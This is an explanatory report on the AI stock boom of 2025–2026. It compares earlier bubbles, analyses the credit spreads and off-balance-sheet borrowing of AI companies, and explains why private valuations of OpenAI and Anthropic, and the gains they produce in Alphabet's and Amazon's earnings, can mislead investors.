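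*Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) covers only the United States. It identifies 65 months in 232 years when share prices had at least doubled over the previous three years. In ten of those cases, prices lost the entire gain within five years, and in seven they doubled again. These cases overlap, so they may represent only one or two historical episodes, and the paper warns against calculating odds from them.

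The same paper extended the industry study to 2024 and repeated it with data from 1871 to 1938. Prices were again roughly flat on average after a boom, and crashes were again more common than usual, but so were large further gains. Goetzmann and colleagues conclude that booms mainly predict volatility, meaning large moves in either direction. Greenwood and colleagues had argued that crashes were more frequent than past volatility alone could explain, and that another large gain became less likely after a very steep rise. That would make a steep boom a warning about the direction of prices.

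Greenwood and colleagues also found that the booms that crashed were more likely than the others to have rising volatility, heavy sales of new shares, an accelerating price and especially large gains among young companies. In the United States, fast revenue growth did not distinguish the two groups, so strong revenue at Nvidia is less reassuring than it may seem. Revenue growth did have some predictive power in other countries.

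Chip shares gained more than 80% in the six months to the end of June 2026, which probably brought them close to the study's threshold for a boom or past it. Based on the industry figures, the chance of a 40% fall within two years would be about one in two. Based on the national figures, the chance for the US market as a whole would be much lower. But AI-related companies made up about half of that market by Bianco's count, far more than an ordinary industry, so neither the industry cases nor the national ones are a close match. After the 40 US industry booms, the wider market earned nothing on average over the next two years.

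### Corrections and warnings before the dot-com crash

The Nasdaq Composite had at least five corrections in the four years before its peak in March 2000. It fell about 17% in the summer of 1996, 14% in early 1997, 12% in October 1997, 30% between July and October 1998, and 13% in the summer of 1999. None of these declines ended the boom. The 1998 fall was deeper than any in the Nasdaq 100 in 2025 or 2026, and the Composite then more than tripled in 17 months.

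Even so, selling at the bottom of the 1998 fall would eventually have looked wise, though only after the seller had missed a large gain. The Nasdaq Composite more than tripled from about 1,419 that October to 5,049 in March 2000, then fell to 1,114 in October 2002.

Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, gave the most famous warning of the period on December 5, 1996, when he asked how anyone could know that "irrational exuberance" had raised share prices too far. Robert Shiller had told him two days earlier that prices were irrationally high. In Advisor Perspectives (2017), an index of US stock market wealth stood at 1,518 on the day of Shiller's warning and reached 3,191 in September 2000. It fell to a low of 1,739 in March 2003, which still left investors who had ignored the warning 15% better off.

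That was a poor gain for more than six years. Short-term government bonds returned more than 25% over the same period, so an investor who had moved into them would have been ahead at the market's low. The conclusion also depends on the index, since the Nasdaq Composite's 2002 low was about 14% below its level at the end of 1996, before dividends. The warning was a reasonable judgment about value, but it was almost useless for predicting the next three years.

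### Warnings of an AI bubble since 2023

Warnings about AI shares began within months of ChatGPT's release. In May 2023, Michael Hartnett, Bank of America's investment strategist, called AI a "baby bubble". In February 2024, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote that the AI bubble was bigger than the technology bubble of the 1990s. Fortune (2025) reports that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, thought AI was probably in a bubble and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected some investors "to lose a lot of money".

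The table shows what the Nasdaq Composite did after six warnings, without dividends.

| Warning | Composite at the time | Change to October 2026 record | Change to November 20, 2026 | Change to December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartnett, May 2023 | 12,658 | +118% | +79% | +91% |
| Slok, February 2024 | 15,997 | +73% | +41% | +51% |
| Altman, August 2025 | 21,623 | +28% | +5% | +12% |
| Bezos, October 3, 2025 | 22,781 | +21% | −1% | +6% |
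| Bank of England, October 8, 2025 | 23,043 | +20% | −2% | +5% |
| BIS, December 8, 2025 | 23,546 | +17% | −4% | +3% |

Investors who sold on the early warnings would have missed large gains, as US shares rose 78% in the three years to January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *AI ‘Fatigue’ Leaves Investors Focused on S&P’s Other 493 Stocks* (2026). By December 2026, cash had earned about as much as the Nasdaq since the warnings of October and December 2025, with far less risk, so investors who acted on those warnings would have given up little.

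None of the six warnings included a date for a fall, and some were not advice to sell. Altman's remark could prove correct even if the index never falls again, since some AI companies will probably fail anyway. A rising index also doesn't show that the warnings were wrong about value in 2023 or 2024. Prices may have been too high at the time and justified only later, by better profits than anyone could reasonably have expected.

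Repeated warnings of a bubble are weak evidence, even if a crash eventually follows one of them. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, notes that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) has warned regularly about possible stock market bubbles in recent years. An institution that warns every year will have warned shortly before the next crash, so judging its skill also requires counting the years when it warned and no crash followed.

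### How much a correction should change the odds

Corrections are common in booms, whether or not the boom ends in a crash. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a correction should change the estimated probability of a crash. The figures here are illustrative.

Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20% chance that a boom will end in a crash. Corrections come first in 90% of the booms that crash, and they also happen in 60% of the booms that don't. Out of 100 such booms, 20 will crash, and 18 of those will have had a correction. Of the other 80, 48 will have had one. The chance of a crash after a correction is therefore

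18 / (18 + 48) ≈ 27%

The correction is only weak evidence of a coming crash, because corrections are one and a half times as common before crashes as in other booms. It raises the chance of a crash from 20% to about 27%. An investor who started at 50%, close to the rate for the steepest industry booms, would move to 60%. The choice between the industry and the national record therefore changes the estimate more than the correction does.

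The Nasdaq 100 had four corrections between February 2025 and November 2026. Applying the formula four times, which would raise the 20% to about 56%, would wrongly treat each correction as a separate piece of evidence. Volatile markets tend to have several corrections whether or not a crash follows. Some also had known causes, such as the April 2025 tariffs, which had little to do with AI.

The same arithmetic applies to the statistical tests. Suppose the Phillips, Shi and Yu test detected every real bubble but also gave a false alarm in 93% of technology booms without one, the rate in Chen and colleagues' price simulations. A positive result would then raise a 20% chance of a bubble to only about 21%. By contrast, a sign that appeared in 60% of booms that crash and 10% of those that don't would raise a 20% chance of a crash to 60%, even though it would miss 40% of crashes.

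## Warning signs in the debt of AI companies

Bond prices are a useful check on share prices because lenders mainly care whether a company can repay, while shareholders may pay a lot for a small chance of enormous profits. Someone who lends $100 to CoreWeave gets back at most $100 plus interest, however successful AI becomes, but can lose most of the money if the company fails. In autumn 2026 investors became more worried that AI companies would not repay, and they stayed worried after share prices began to recover.

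### What credit spreads measure

A credit spread is the extra yield a borrower pays over a government bond of similar maturity. If ten-year US government bonds yield 5% and a company's ten-year bonds yield 7%, the spread is two percentage points. A general rise in interest rates raises both yields, so it doesn't widen the spread by itself. Spreads can therefore help show whether AI shares fell because of interest rates or because investors had begun to doubt the companies.

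Investors can also buy a credit default swap, which works like insurance. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026) reports that swaps on Oracle's debt cost 2.88 percentage points in mid-October, or $2.88 a year to insure $100 of bonds.

Dividing the fee by the loss in a default gives a rough probability of default. If lenders lose $60 of every $100, a common assumption, Oracle's fee implies a 4.8% chance of default each year, or about 22% over five years. The true chance is usually much lower, because sellers of this insurance also want a reward for taking the risk. Nvidia's swaps cost about $1.45 on November 20, which implies a 12% chance of default within five years. Historically, well under 1% of companies with Nvidia's AA credit rating have defaulted that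 quickly.

Wider spreads don't necessarily mean that shares are overpriced. Suppose a company has $100 of assets and owes $50, so its shares are worth $50. It puts everything into data centers that are equally likely to be worth $160 or $40. Shareholders will get $110 or nothing, an average of $55. Lenders will get $50 or $40, an average of $45. The shares gain 10% and the debt loses 10%, although the assets are still worth $100 on average.

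### From profits to borrowing

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta increased their combined capital expenditure from roughly $150 billion in 2023 to about $400 billion in 2025, and paid for most of it with cash from their existing businesses. In 2026 that cash no longer covered their capital expenditure. A company that takes in $120 billion from its operations and spends $90 billion on data centers has free cash flow of $30 billion. If it spends $150 billion instead, it has to find $30 billion elsewhere.

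The ECB found that most US hyperscalers were in the second position in 2026. *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* (Colliander, 2026) reports that they had sold more than $200 billion of bonds in the US market that year, rivalling financial companies as the largest issuers. Croucher reports that the ECB cites forecasts that capital spending by the biggest US technology companies will total about $5.5 trillion by 2030.

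The Federal Reserve's broader measure covers all debt tied to advanced computing. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of it by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Excluding bonds from financial companies, its share of new investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively safe, rose from less than 6% to about 31%.

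Negative free cash flow makes a company more dependent on lenders or shareholders, but it isn't a sign of distress in itself. Amazon's was negative in 2021 and 2022, when it was building warehouses, and then recovered.

### How Meta financed Hyperion

Some of the borrowing doesn't appear as debt in the accounts of the company that will use the data center. Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana, which it financed in October 2025, works as follows:

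1. Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital set up a joint venture to own the site. The funds took 80% and Meta kept 20%.
2. Blue Owl's side raised about $27 billion by selling bonds, and the money pays for construction.
3. Meta rents the buildings once they are ready. The first lease lasts four years, and Meta can extend it.
4. The rent covers the payments to bondholders.
5. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years and the site is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference, up to a limit.

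Meta doesn't report the bonds as its own debt because it neither issued them nor controls the joint venture. US accounting rules also let a company leave a lease off its balance sheet until the building goes into use. The ECB calls such commitments "debt-like in economic terms" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*).

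The bonds had an A+ rating and yielded 6.58%. Meta's ordinary 20-year bonds paid about 5.5% later that month, so the arrangement cost roughly one percentage point more, or $270 million a year on $27 billion. In return, Meta reports less debt on its balance sheet and can leave the arrangement after four years, and the bondholders bear any loss beyond its guarantee.

### The ECB and Federal Reserve estimates

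Both central banks tried to add up these commitments as of mid-2026. The Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion at Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Over $1 trillion of this was in leases that had not yet started. The other $2 trillion or more was in guarantees like Meta's and take-or-pay contracts, in which a customer must pay for an agreed amount whether or not it uses it.

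The ECB estimated these commitments at more than $4 trillion. Its estimate included Anthropic as well as the same seven companies and used a different method, so the gap between the two figures doesn't mean that commitments were growing. Including Anthropic probably accounts for part of the gap, since AI developers have promised to buy a lot of computing power. Some of those promises are to other companies in the group, such as Anthropic's commitment to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud service.

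Both totals are very large compared with the seven companies' ordinary debt, which Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr expected to exceed $800 billion by the end of 2026. But the Federal Reserve warns that its figure is "not directly comparable" with debt. The figure includes undiscounted future payments and the maximum possible cost of guarantees. The companies can also use or sell the computing power they pay for, unless demand for AI falls short. The commitments would matter most then, because the companies would have to keep paying even though their revenue was lower than expected.

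### Default swaps and share prices

The table shows the yearly cost of insuring $100 of each company's debt for five years. A blank means no comparable figure is available.

| Date | Oracle | CoreWeave | Nvidia | Share prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | About $0.36 | | | Nasdaq 100 back at a record by the end of the month |
| Early December 2025 | About $1.28 | | | Recovering from the November dip |
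| October 14, 2026 | $2.88 | Over $10 | Record | Eight days after the Nasdaq 100's record close |
| November 20, 2026 | | | $1.45 | Lowest close of the autumn |
| November 24, 2026 | $3.56 | About $13.25 | $1.43 | AI shares fell after Monday's jump |
| November 25, 2026 | New record | $15.34 at its highest | New record | Nasdaq Composite −0.6% |

The cost of insuring Oracle's debt with credit default swaps more than tripled in 2025, mostly after the company's shares peaked in September. The swaps were a poor warning about technology shares in general, because the Nasdaq 100 reached new records in June and October 2026.

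Swap prices gave a better warning in October 2026. Those for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia had all reached records by the middle of the month, two weeks before Alphabet's worst day and five weeks before the market's low, but still too late to warn of the peak. CoreWeave's shares fell 15% on October 14, so the company's shareholders and lenders became alarmed at about the same time.

Swap prices then kept rising after share prices turned upward. Nvidia's shares jumped 31% on November 23, but the cost of insuring its debt was back near its record the next morning and passed it a day later, according to Eastmoney's *AI债务风险骤升* (2026). Some of this concern was specific to Nvidia. S&P Global Ratings said on November 25 that it might lower the company's rating within 90 days because Jensen Huang's departure and return had exposed weaknesses in the board's independence and oversight.

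Research is mixed on whether credit default swap prices or share prices move first. *Insider Trading in Credit Derivatives* (Acharya and Johnson, 2007) found that swap prices sometimes moved first before bad news about a company, especially if the company borrowed from many banks. *Are Credit Default Swaps a Sideshow?* (Hilscher, Pollet and Wilson, 2015) covered a larger group of US companies and found that share prices usually moved first. The record of 2025 and 2026 doesn't settle the question for AI companies.

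### Whether heavy borrowing alone widened spreads

Spreads can also widen because a company is selling a lot of bonds. Insurers and bond funds limit how much they lend to any one borrower. When they reach those limits, the company has to offer higher yields to attract new lenders, even if nobody thinks it has become less likely to repay.

There is good evidence that supply and demand in the bond market affect credit spreads, as well as default risk. *The Determinants of Credit Spread Changes* (Collin-Dufresne, Goldstein and Martin, 2001) found that measures of default risk explained only about a quarter of monthly changes in US companies' spreads, and attributed much of the rest to supply and demand in the bond market. ECB president Christine Lagarde (2026) told members of the European Parliament that heavy bond sales had raised hyperscalers' borrowing costs in dollars and euros, with only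 small and temporary effects on similar companies.

The ECB also found that hyperscalers' spreads had widened compared with those of other companies with the same credit ratings, especially on long-term bonds. It suggested that investors might think the ratings are too generous. But a heavy supply of long-term bonds could also widen spreads, and Colliander reports that hyperscalers account for almost 8% of investment-grade euro bonds with more than ten years left to run.

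Supply may explain much of the change for Alphabet or Amazon, whose swaps cost far less than Oracle's. It is a poor explanation for CoreWeave, which was making losses and owed nearly $50 billion. CoreWeave's bonds due in 2032 were trading at 77 cents on the dollar in mid-October, and by late November its swaps implied a more than 70% chance of default within five years. Even if the true chance was half that, investors were worried about getting their money back. The two explanations also overlap, since a company that borrows more becomes riskier.

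Until late October this worry was mostly confined to AI companies. In its November report, the Federal Reserve found that spreads had changed little on investment-grade bonds as a whole and had risen slightly on riskier bonds, according to 第一财经's *美联储重磅报告* (2026). By November 25 a swap index covering many investment-grade US companies was at its highest since March 31, so some of the concern had spread. Bond investors disagreed about whether the concern was excessive. Robert Cohen of DoubleLine, an investment firm that had warned of an AI bubble, thought yields had become high enough to make the debt worth buying.

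### The telecom boom and its debts

The telecom boom of the late 1990s shows how a fall in share prices can become a credit problem. Companies such as Global Crossing and WorldCom laid fiber-optic cable and paid for much of it by selling shares and bonds. Internet traffic was roughly doubling each year, but some executives claimed it was doubling every 100 days, which would mean growing more than twelvefold a year.

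When telecom shares fell in 2000, issuing new shares became an expensive way to raise money. Lenders then demanded higher yields, and companies that needed new loans to finish their networks or repay old debts ran short of cash. So much cable was unused that the price of carrying data also collapsed, which reduced the income from finished networks. Builders canceled orders, and this hurt equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel, which had lent some customers the money to buy their products.

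Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 and WorldCom in July, about two years after the Nasdaq peaked. WorldCom's bankruptcy was the largest in US history at the time, though a huge accounting fraud contributed to it. If AI shares fall, a lack of defaults in the first months would therefore be weak evidence that AI companies' debt is safe.

Demand eventually caught up with the networks, according to Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond research cited by Croucher, but by then many of the original investors had lost their money. Global Crossing was worth more than $40 billion at its peak. In 2003 a Singaporean company bought a 61.5% stake in it for $250 million, and in 2011 a competitor bought the whole business for about $3 billion, including debt.

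AI companies might have less time to wait for customers than the telecom builders did. Fiber-optic cable lasts for decades, while AI chips can become outdated within several years. If demand came late, the buildings and power connections would be more likely to still be useful than the chips. However, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet have large profits from other businesses, which most of the telecom builders lacked, though CoreWeave is more like those builders.

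### Who would lose money

The ECB compares its concerns about AI debt with the dot-com and subprime mortgage bubbles, but it does not call AI a bubble. Off-balance-sheet commitments and circular financing make it hard to judge how much companies owe and how strong demand is. Many loans also last longer than the chips they pay for. If a company borrows $100 for chips and repays $10 a year, it still owes $50 after five years, when it may need to buy replacements.

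If earnings disappoint, the ECB expects the hidden debt to appear gradually on companies' balance sheets and their credit ratings to suffer. Lichtenberg compares this with Citigroup's decision in December 2007 to take back $49 billion of assets it had kept off its books. The comparison is imperfect because Citigroup acted all at once and during a banking crisis.

Euro area banks have limited direct exposure to AI-related assets, but the ECB says a fall in these assets could hurt the investment funds and other lenders to which the banks are closely linked. US technology and AI companies make up 16% to 26% of the shares that such euro area institutions hold. Lagarde expects falling share prices to do more damage in the euro area than defaults would, since investors there own little AI debt.

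In the United States, life insurers, high-yield bond funds and private lenders hold most of the riskier parts of data-center debt, Lichtenberg reports. Barr warned that this complexity can make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-center developers, private lenders and utilities, though that figure includes borrowers who could repay even if AI spending fell sharply.

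## How private AI companies are valued and why the figures mislead

Demand for the new data centers depends heavily on a few AI developers. The two largest, OpenAI and Anthropic, were private for most of the boom, so they had no daily share price. Their reported valuations came from occasional share sales. These tend to overstate what the whole company is worth, and they can stay the same for months while listed AI shares rise or fall steeply.

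### How a funding round produces a valuation

In a funding round, a company sells new shares to a few investors at a price they negotiate. If an investor pays $1 billion for 10% of the shares, news reports say the company is worth $10 billion. This is the post-money valuation, the price per new share multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones. Subtracting the new cash gives the pre-money valuation, here $9 billion.

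The calculation treats all shares as equally valuable, but the new ones usually carry rights that the others lack. The most common is a liquidation preference. If another company buys the start-up, the investor can either take 10% of the proceeds or get its $1 billion back before other shareholders are paid. Founders and employees generally own common shares, which have no such protection.

If a buyer pays $5 billion, a 10% share would be only $500 million, so the investor takes the $1 billion instead. The other shareholders, who own 90% of the company, divide the remaining $4 billion. An employee with 1% of the shares, worth $100 million at the headline valuation, receives about $44 million.

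| Sale price | New investor | All other shareholders | Employee with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $2 billion | $18 billion | $200 million |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion | $100 million |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | $44 million |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing | Nothing |

Lenders come before all of these shareholders. If several groups of investors have preferences, their contracts set the order.

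This protection can make the headline valuation too high even on the day of the round. If, for example, the company is equally likely to sell for $14 billion or $600 million, the new investor will get either $1.4 billion or the whole $600 million. That averages $1 billion, so the price was fair. But the company as a whole is worth $7.3 billion on average, so the headline figure of $10 billion is 37% too high.

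### How large the overstatement is

Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, estimated the overstatement for 135 US unicorns, private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. Their method has four steps:

1. Read each company's legal filings to find out what every class of shares would receive in a sale, a failure or an IPO.
2. Model many possible futures for the company and calculate each class's payout in each of them.
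3. Find the company value at which the newest shares are worth exactly what investors paid for them.
4. Compare that value with the reported valuation.

Reported valuations were on average 48% above this estimate of fair value, and 14 were more than double it. A company with a reported valuation of $1.48 billion would typically be worth about $1 billion. Gornall and Strebulaev calculated that 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion and so weren't really unicorns. At 30% of the companies, recent investors ranked ahead of all other investors. At 24% they could block a low-priced IPO, and at 15% the company had promised them a minimum return in an IPO.

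In 2014 the payments company Square sold shares at $15.46 each, for a headline valuation of $6 billion, and guaranteed the buyers at least $18.56 a share in an IPO. When it went public a year later at $9 a share, the buyers received extra shares to make up the difference, at the expense of the other owners. Stanford GSB (2017) puts the company's value just before the IPO at $2.66 billion, less than half the headline figure.

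The 48% figure shouldn't be applied directly to OpenAI or Anthropic. The study covers an earlier generation of start-ups, most of them worth a few billion dollars at most, and outsiders don't know all the terms of the AI companies' rounds. Few buyers could afford a company valued at $1 trillion, so its investors expect to sell after an IPO. Preferred shares normally become common shares at an IPO and lose their priority. The overstatement may therefore be smaller for the largest AI developers, unless their investors have an IPO guarantee.

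The study also assumes that the newest investors paid a fair price. If they overpaid because of a bubble, the method wouldn't detect it, and the true overstatement would be larger.

### Why private valuations move rarely and in steps

OpenAI's fundraising in autumn 2026 shows how slowly a private valuation can respond to the stock market. In September, investors offered money at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI wanted $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). By October 25, the company had lowered its target to $1.25 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). On November 6, the day after the Nasdaq 100 lost 6.4%, Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reported the first $11 billion, still at $1.25 trillion. By November 12, the total had reached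 $15 billion at the same valuation, according to a CNBC report relayed by 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). AI shares then had their worst week of the autumn, but OpenAI's headline valuation stayed at $1.25 trillion.

Journalists could present this round as good or bad news. The valuation was 17% below the one OpenAI first sought but, as its finance chief, Sarah Friar, pointed out, nearly 50% above the March valuation (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026)). The comparison with March is weak evidence about the autumn, because listed chip shares also rose enormously in between.

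Private valuations are slow to fall, partly because a company usually raises money only once or twice a year and can choose when. If investors are gloomy, it can wait, raise less, or keep the headline price high by offering better protection, such as a guaranteed return in an IPO. The price is also set only by investors who agree to buy. The $15 billion bought about 1.2% of OpenAI at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and investors who thought that far too high stayed away. In a listed company, skeptical owners can sell at any time and other skeptics can short the shares. Short selling is almost impossible in a private company because there are hardly any shares to borrow.

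Between funding rounds, funds that own private shares have to estimate their value. One manager may keep the price from the last round while another lowers it because the shares of similar listed companies have fallen. *Private Company Valuations by Mutual Funds* (Agarwal, Barber and colleagues, 2023) found that US mutual funds changed their estimates only about every two and a half quarters on average, that different fund companies valued the same shares differently, and that the estimates often jumped at a new round. A fund that rarely updates its prices will appear less volatile than the stock market even if its holdings are just as risky.

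Steady private valuations during a sell-off are poor evidence that AI developers have escaped it. The asking price is sometimes more informative. By early November, some investors were valuing Anthropic's planned IPO at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion, Reuters reported. That 25% cut was larger than the Nasdaq 100's fall at the time, but the valuations were opinions, and nobody had yet traded at either price.

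### Employee sales, secondary markets and listed funds

Some private shares change hands between funding rounds. In a tender offer, the company lets employees sell shares to investors it has approved, at a price agreed in advance. OpenAI's staff sold $6.6 billion of shares this way in October 2025, at a valuation of $500 billion. The company received none of that money. A tender offer can provide a more recent price than the last funding round, but the company controls who can buy and sell, and how much.

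Brokers and online platforms also match individual buyers and sellers of private shares. Deals are small, and the company that issued the shares can often block them. Many investors instead buy into a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold the shares and usually charges fees. Sometimes one vehicle owns part of another, and each charges a fee. OpenAI warned in August 2025 that it would not recognize share transfers it hadn't approved, so a buyer could end up with nothing.

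Shares in a private company can trade at a discount on secondary markets even when investors still have faith in the company. Employees sell common shares, which should cost less than preferred shares, and buyers want a lower price because the shares are hard to resell. A premium can arise simply because many people want the shares and few owners are allowed to sell.

Listed funds that hold private shares show the effect of scarcity most clearly. Destiny Tech100, a fund with stakes in SpaceX and OpenAI, listed in New York in March 2024. Within two weeks its shares briefly traded at about 20 times their last reported net asset value. That value may have been out of date, but SpaceX and OpenAI had not become 20 times as valuable. Trading firms couldn't close the gap by creating new fund shares, as they do with an ETF, because Destiny had a fixed number of shares. Such a premium is evidence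 of excitement among small investors, but it makes the fund's share price a bad estimate of what the private companies are worth.

### Valuations set against revenue

Investors often divide a young company's valuation by its annualized revenue because the company may have no profit to use instead. Annualized revenue is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by 12. A month with $2 billion of sales gives $24 billion, even if the company sold much less over the past year. For a fast-growing company, this figure is more up to date than last year's revenue, but it is a reliable guide to the coming year only if customers keep spending at the latest rate.

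The table gives headline valuations and the nearest available revenue figures. A blank means no comparable figure is available.

| Company and date | Source of the price | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Employee share sale | $500 billion | About $13 billion | 38 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Funding round | $852 billion | Over $20 billion (end of 2025) | Less than 43 |
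| OpenAI, November 2026 | Funding round | $1.25 trillion | About $50 billion (September) | 25 |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Funding round | $183 billion | Over $5 billion | Less than 37 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Funding round | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | Funding round | $965 billion | Over $30 billion (April) | Less than 32 |
| xAI, February 2026 | Purchase by SpaceX | $250 billion | | |
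| SpaceX, June 2026 | IPO | $1.77 trillion | | |

The $965 billion and $1.77 trillion figures come from Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX just handed Google the biggest profit quarter*, and the $852 billion figure comes from Parameter, a news site. Roytburg measures Anthropic's increase from $350 billion, which matches its pre-money valuation in February. Investors then added $30 billion, bringing the post-money valuation to $380 billion. Comparing the pre-money figure with a later post-money one slightly overstates the increase.

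Not all of these prices came from independent buyers. Elon Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI when SpaceX bought xAI, so the $250 billion price for xAI is weak evidence of what an outsider would have paid. A year before its IPO, SpaceX was valued at $400 billion, but most of its business was rockets and satellite internet rather than AI.

OpenAI's valuation grew two and a half times between October 2025 and November 2026, while its annualized revenue nearly quadrupled. It therefore became cheaper relative to its revenue, as many listed AI companies did. But revenue isn't profit, and OpenAI would need about $160 billion of annual profit by 2036 to justify its $1.25 trillion valuation on the assumptions used earlier for a $5 trillion company (a 10% annual return for ten years and a final price of 20 times earnings). That profit is more than three times OpenAI's annualized revenue in September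 2026. The company would need to earn even more if it kept selling new shares to pay for computing power, because today's owners would then get a smaller part of the profit.

Claims of profit can also mislead. Anthropic reportedly told investors that it made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, but Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, notes that the figure left out the cost of paying staff in shares. Most of the quarter also came before Anthropic signed computing deals that will cost it hundreds of billions of dollars.

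### Whether OpenAI's revenue was $70 billion or $50 billion

In September 2026 news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion, but on October 8 they reported that it was about $50 billion. AI shares fell on the news, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026). Both figures came from information OpenAI had given investors (*OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication*, The Irish Times, 2026).

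The two figures differ in how sales through partners are counted. Suppose a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use an AI model, and the provider keeps $30 (an illustrative share). The developer can record revenue of $100 and a cost of $30, or just revenue of $70, and ends up with $70 either way. US accounting rules allow the first method if the developer is effectively the seller and the cloud provider its agent, which depends on details such as who is responsible for delivering the service. Mills reports that Anthropic records the full amount and OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. OpenAI had produced the $70 billion figure because investors wanted to compare the company with Anthropic.

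A $1.25 trillion valuation is 25 times OpenAI's revenue by OpenAI's method of counting revenue and about 18 times by Anthropic's. Comparing OpenAI's multiple of 25 with a multiple based on Anthropic's method therefore makes Anthropic look cheaper than it should. The table above has the same problem.

The change to $50 billion mattered for estimates of OpenAI's growth, though it didn't mean that customers were paying less than anyone had thought. By OpenAI's own method, its annualized revenue was a little over $20 billion at the end of 2025. Growth from there to $50 billion in nine months was an increase of about 150%, compared with about 250% if the figure had been $70 billion. Investors who mixed the two methods had overestimated how fast demand was rising and had reason to lower their forecasts. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*,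 investors treat annualized revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic as the clearest signal of demand for AI, which may be why a change in one private company's figures moved listed shares.

### How private valuations enter listed companies' profits

Alphabet and Amazon own large stakes in Anthropic. Under US accounting rules, a company with a minority stake in a private firm can generally keep it on the books at cost until someone pays a different price for similar shares. The company then adjusts the value of its stake and records the change as a gain or loss. If it paid $1 billion for 5% of a start-up, and a new funding round implies that the stake is worth $3 billion, it reports $2 billion of extra profit before tax without receiving any cash.

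Alphabet reported net income of $112.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier. Roytburg found that $77.1 billion of this came from such gains on shares in other companies, which totaled $99 billion before tax. The gains accounted for $6.26 of Alphabet's $9.11 in earnings per share. At an illustrative share price of $400, Alphabet would cost 11 times annualized earnings with the gains and 35 times without them.

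It is unclear how much of this came from Anthropic. Roytburg names Anthropic and SpaceX as the main sources, while a report in Fortune (2026) the next day attributed it mostly to SpaceX. Alphabet owned about 6% of SpaceX at the end of 2025. A stake of that size would have gained about $82 billion as SpaceX's valuation rose from $400 billion to $1.77 trillion. Some of that rise happened before the second quarter, however, so Alphabet may have recorded part of the gain earlier.

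Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of other income before tax in the same quarter, primarily gains from Anthropic. Its net income more than tripled to $62.6 billion, while its operating income, which excludes these gains, rose 43%.

The effect reversed in the third quarter. Alphabet lost $8.66 billion on its shares in other companies, after a gain of $10.73 billion a year earlier, and its net income fell 24% (Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026)). The loss reduced net income by $6.7 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026). If the tax effect was similar in both years, Alphabet's net income excluding gains and losses on these shares rose by roughly 24%. Net income was therefore a misleading measure of the AI business in both quarters, in opposite directions.

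Amazon (2026) likewise reported a small fall in third-quarter net income, even though its operating income rose from $17.4 billion to $28.1 billion. Net income fell mainly because Amazon had recorded a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic a year earlier. Its gains on Anthropic made profits look much healthier but did not help pay for its data centers, and its free cash flow over the 12 months to September was −$42.4 billion.

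The gains are real, since Amazon's stake in Anthropic is valuable and Amazon could eventually sell some of it. But including them in a price-earnings ratio treats a one-time revaluation as if it would happen every year. It also makes the ratio partly circular as a test for overpricing. If Anthropic's valuation is too high, so are the profits of Amazon and Alphabet, which both own stakes in it, and their shares look cheaper than they are.

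Alphabet is also one of Anthropic's suppliers. By July 2026, Alphabet had invested $13.3 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $30 billion more, and Anthropic had promised to buy computing power from Google Cloud. The tax consultant Robert Willens told Fortune that Alphabet was "able to control or influence the value of one of their own assets". This is less of a concern when outside investors set the price in a funding round, and even less of one since Anthropic's IPO, because the shares now have a public price.

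### SoftBank as a stand-in for OpenAI

OpenAI was still private in November 2026, so many investors treated shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, as a way to bet on it. By the end of March 2026 SoftBank had put $34.6 billion into OpenAI and valued its stake at $79.6 billion, according to Envalith, a website that summarizes company filings.

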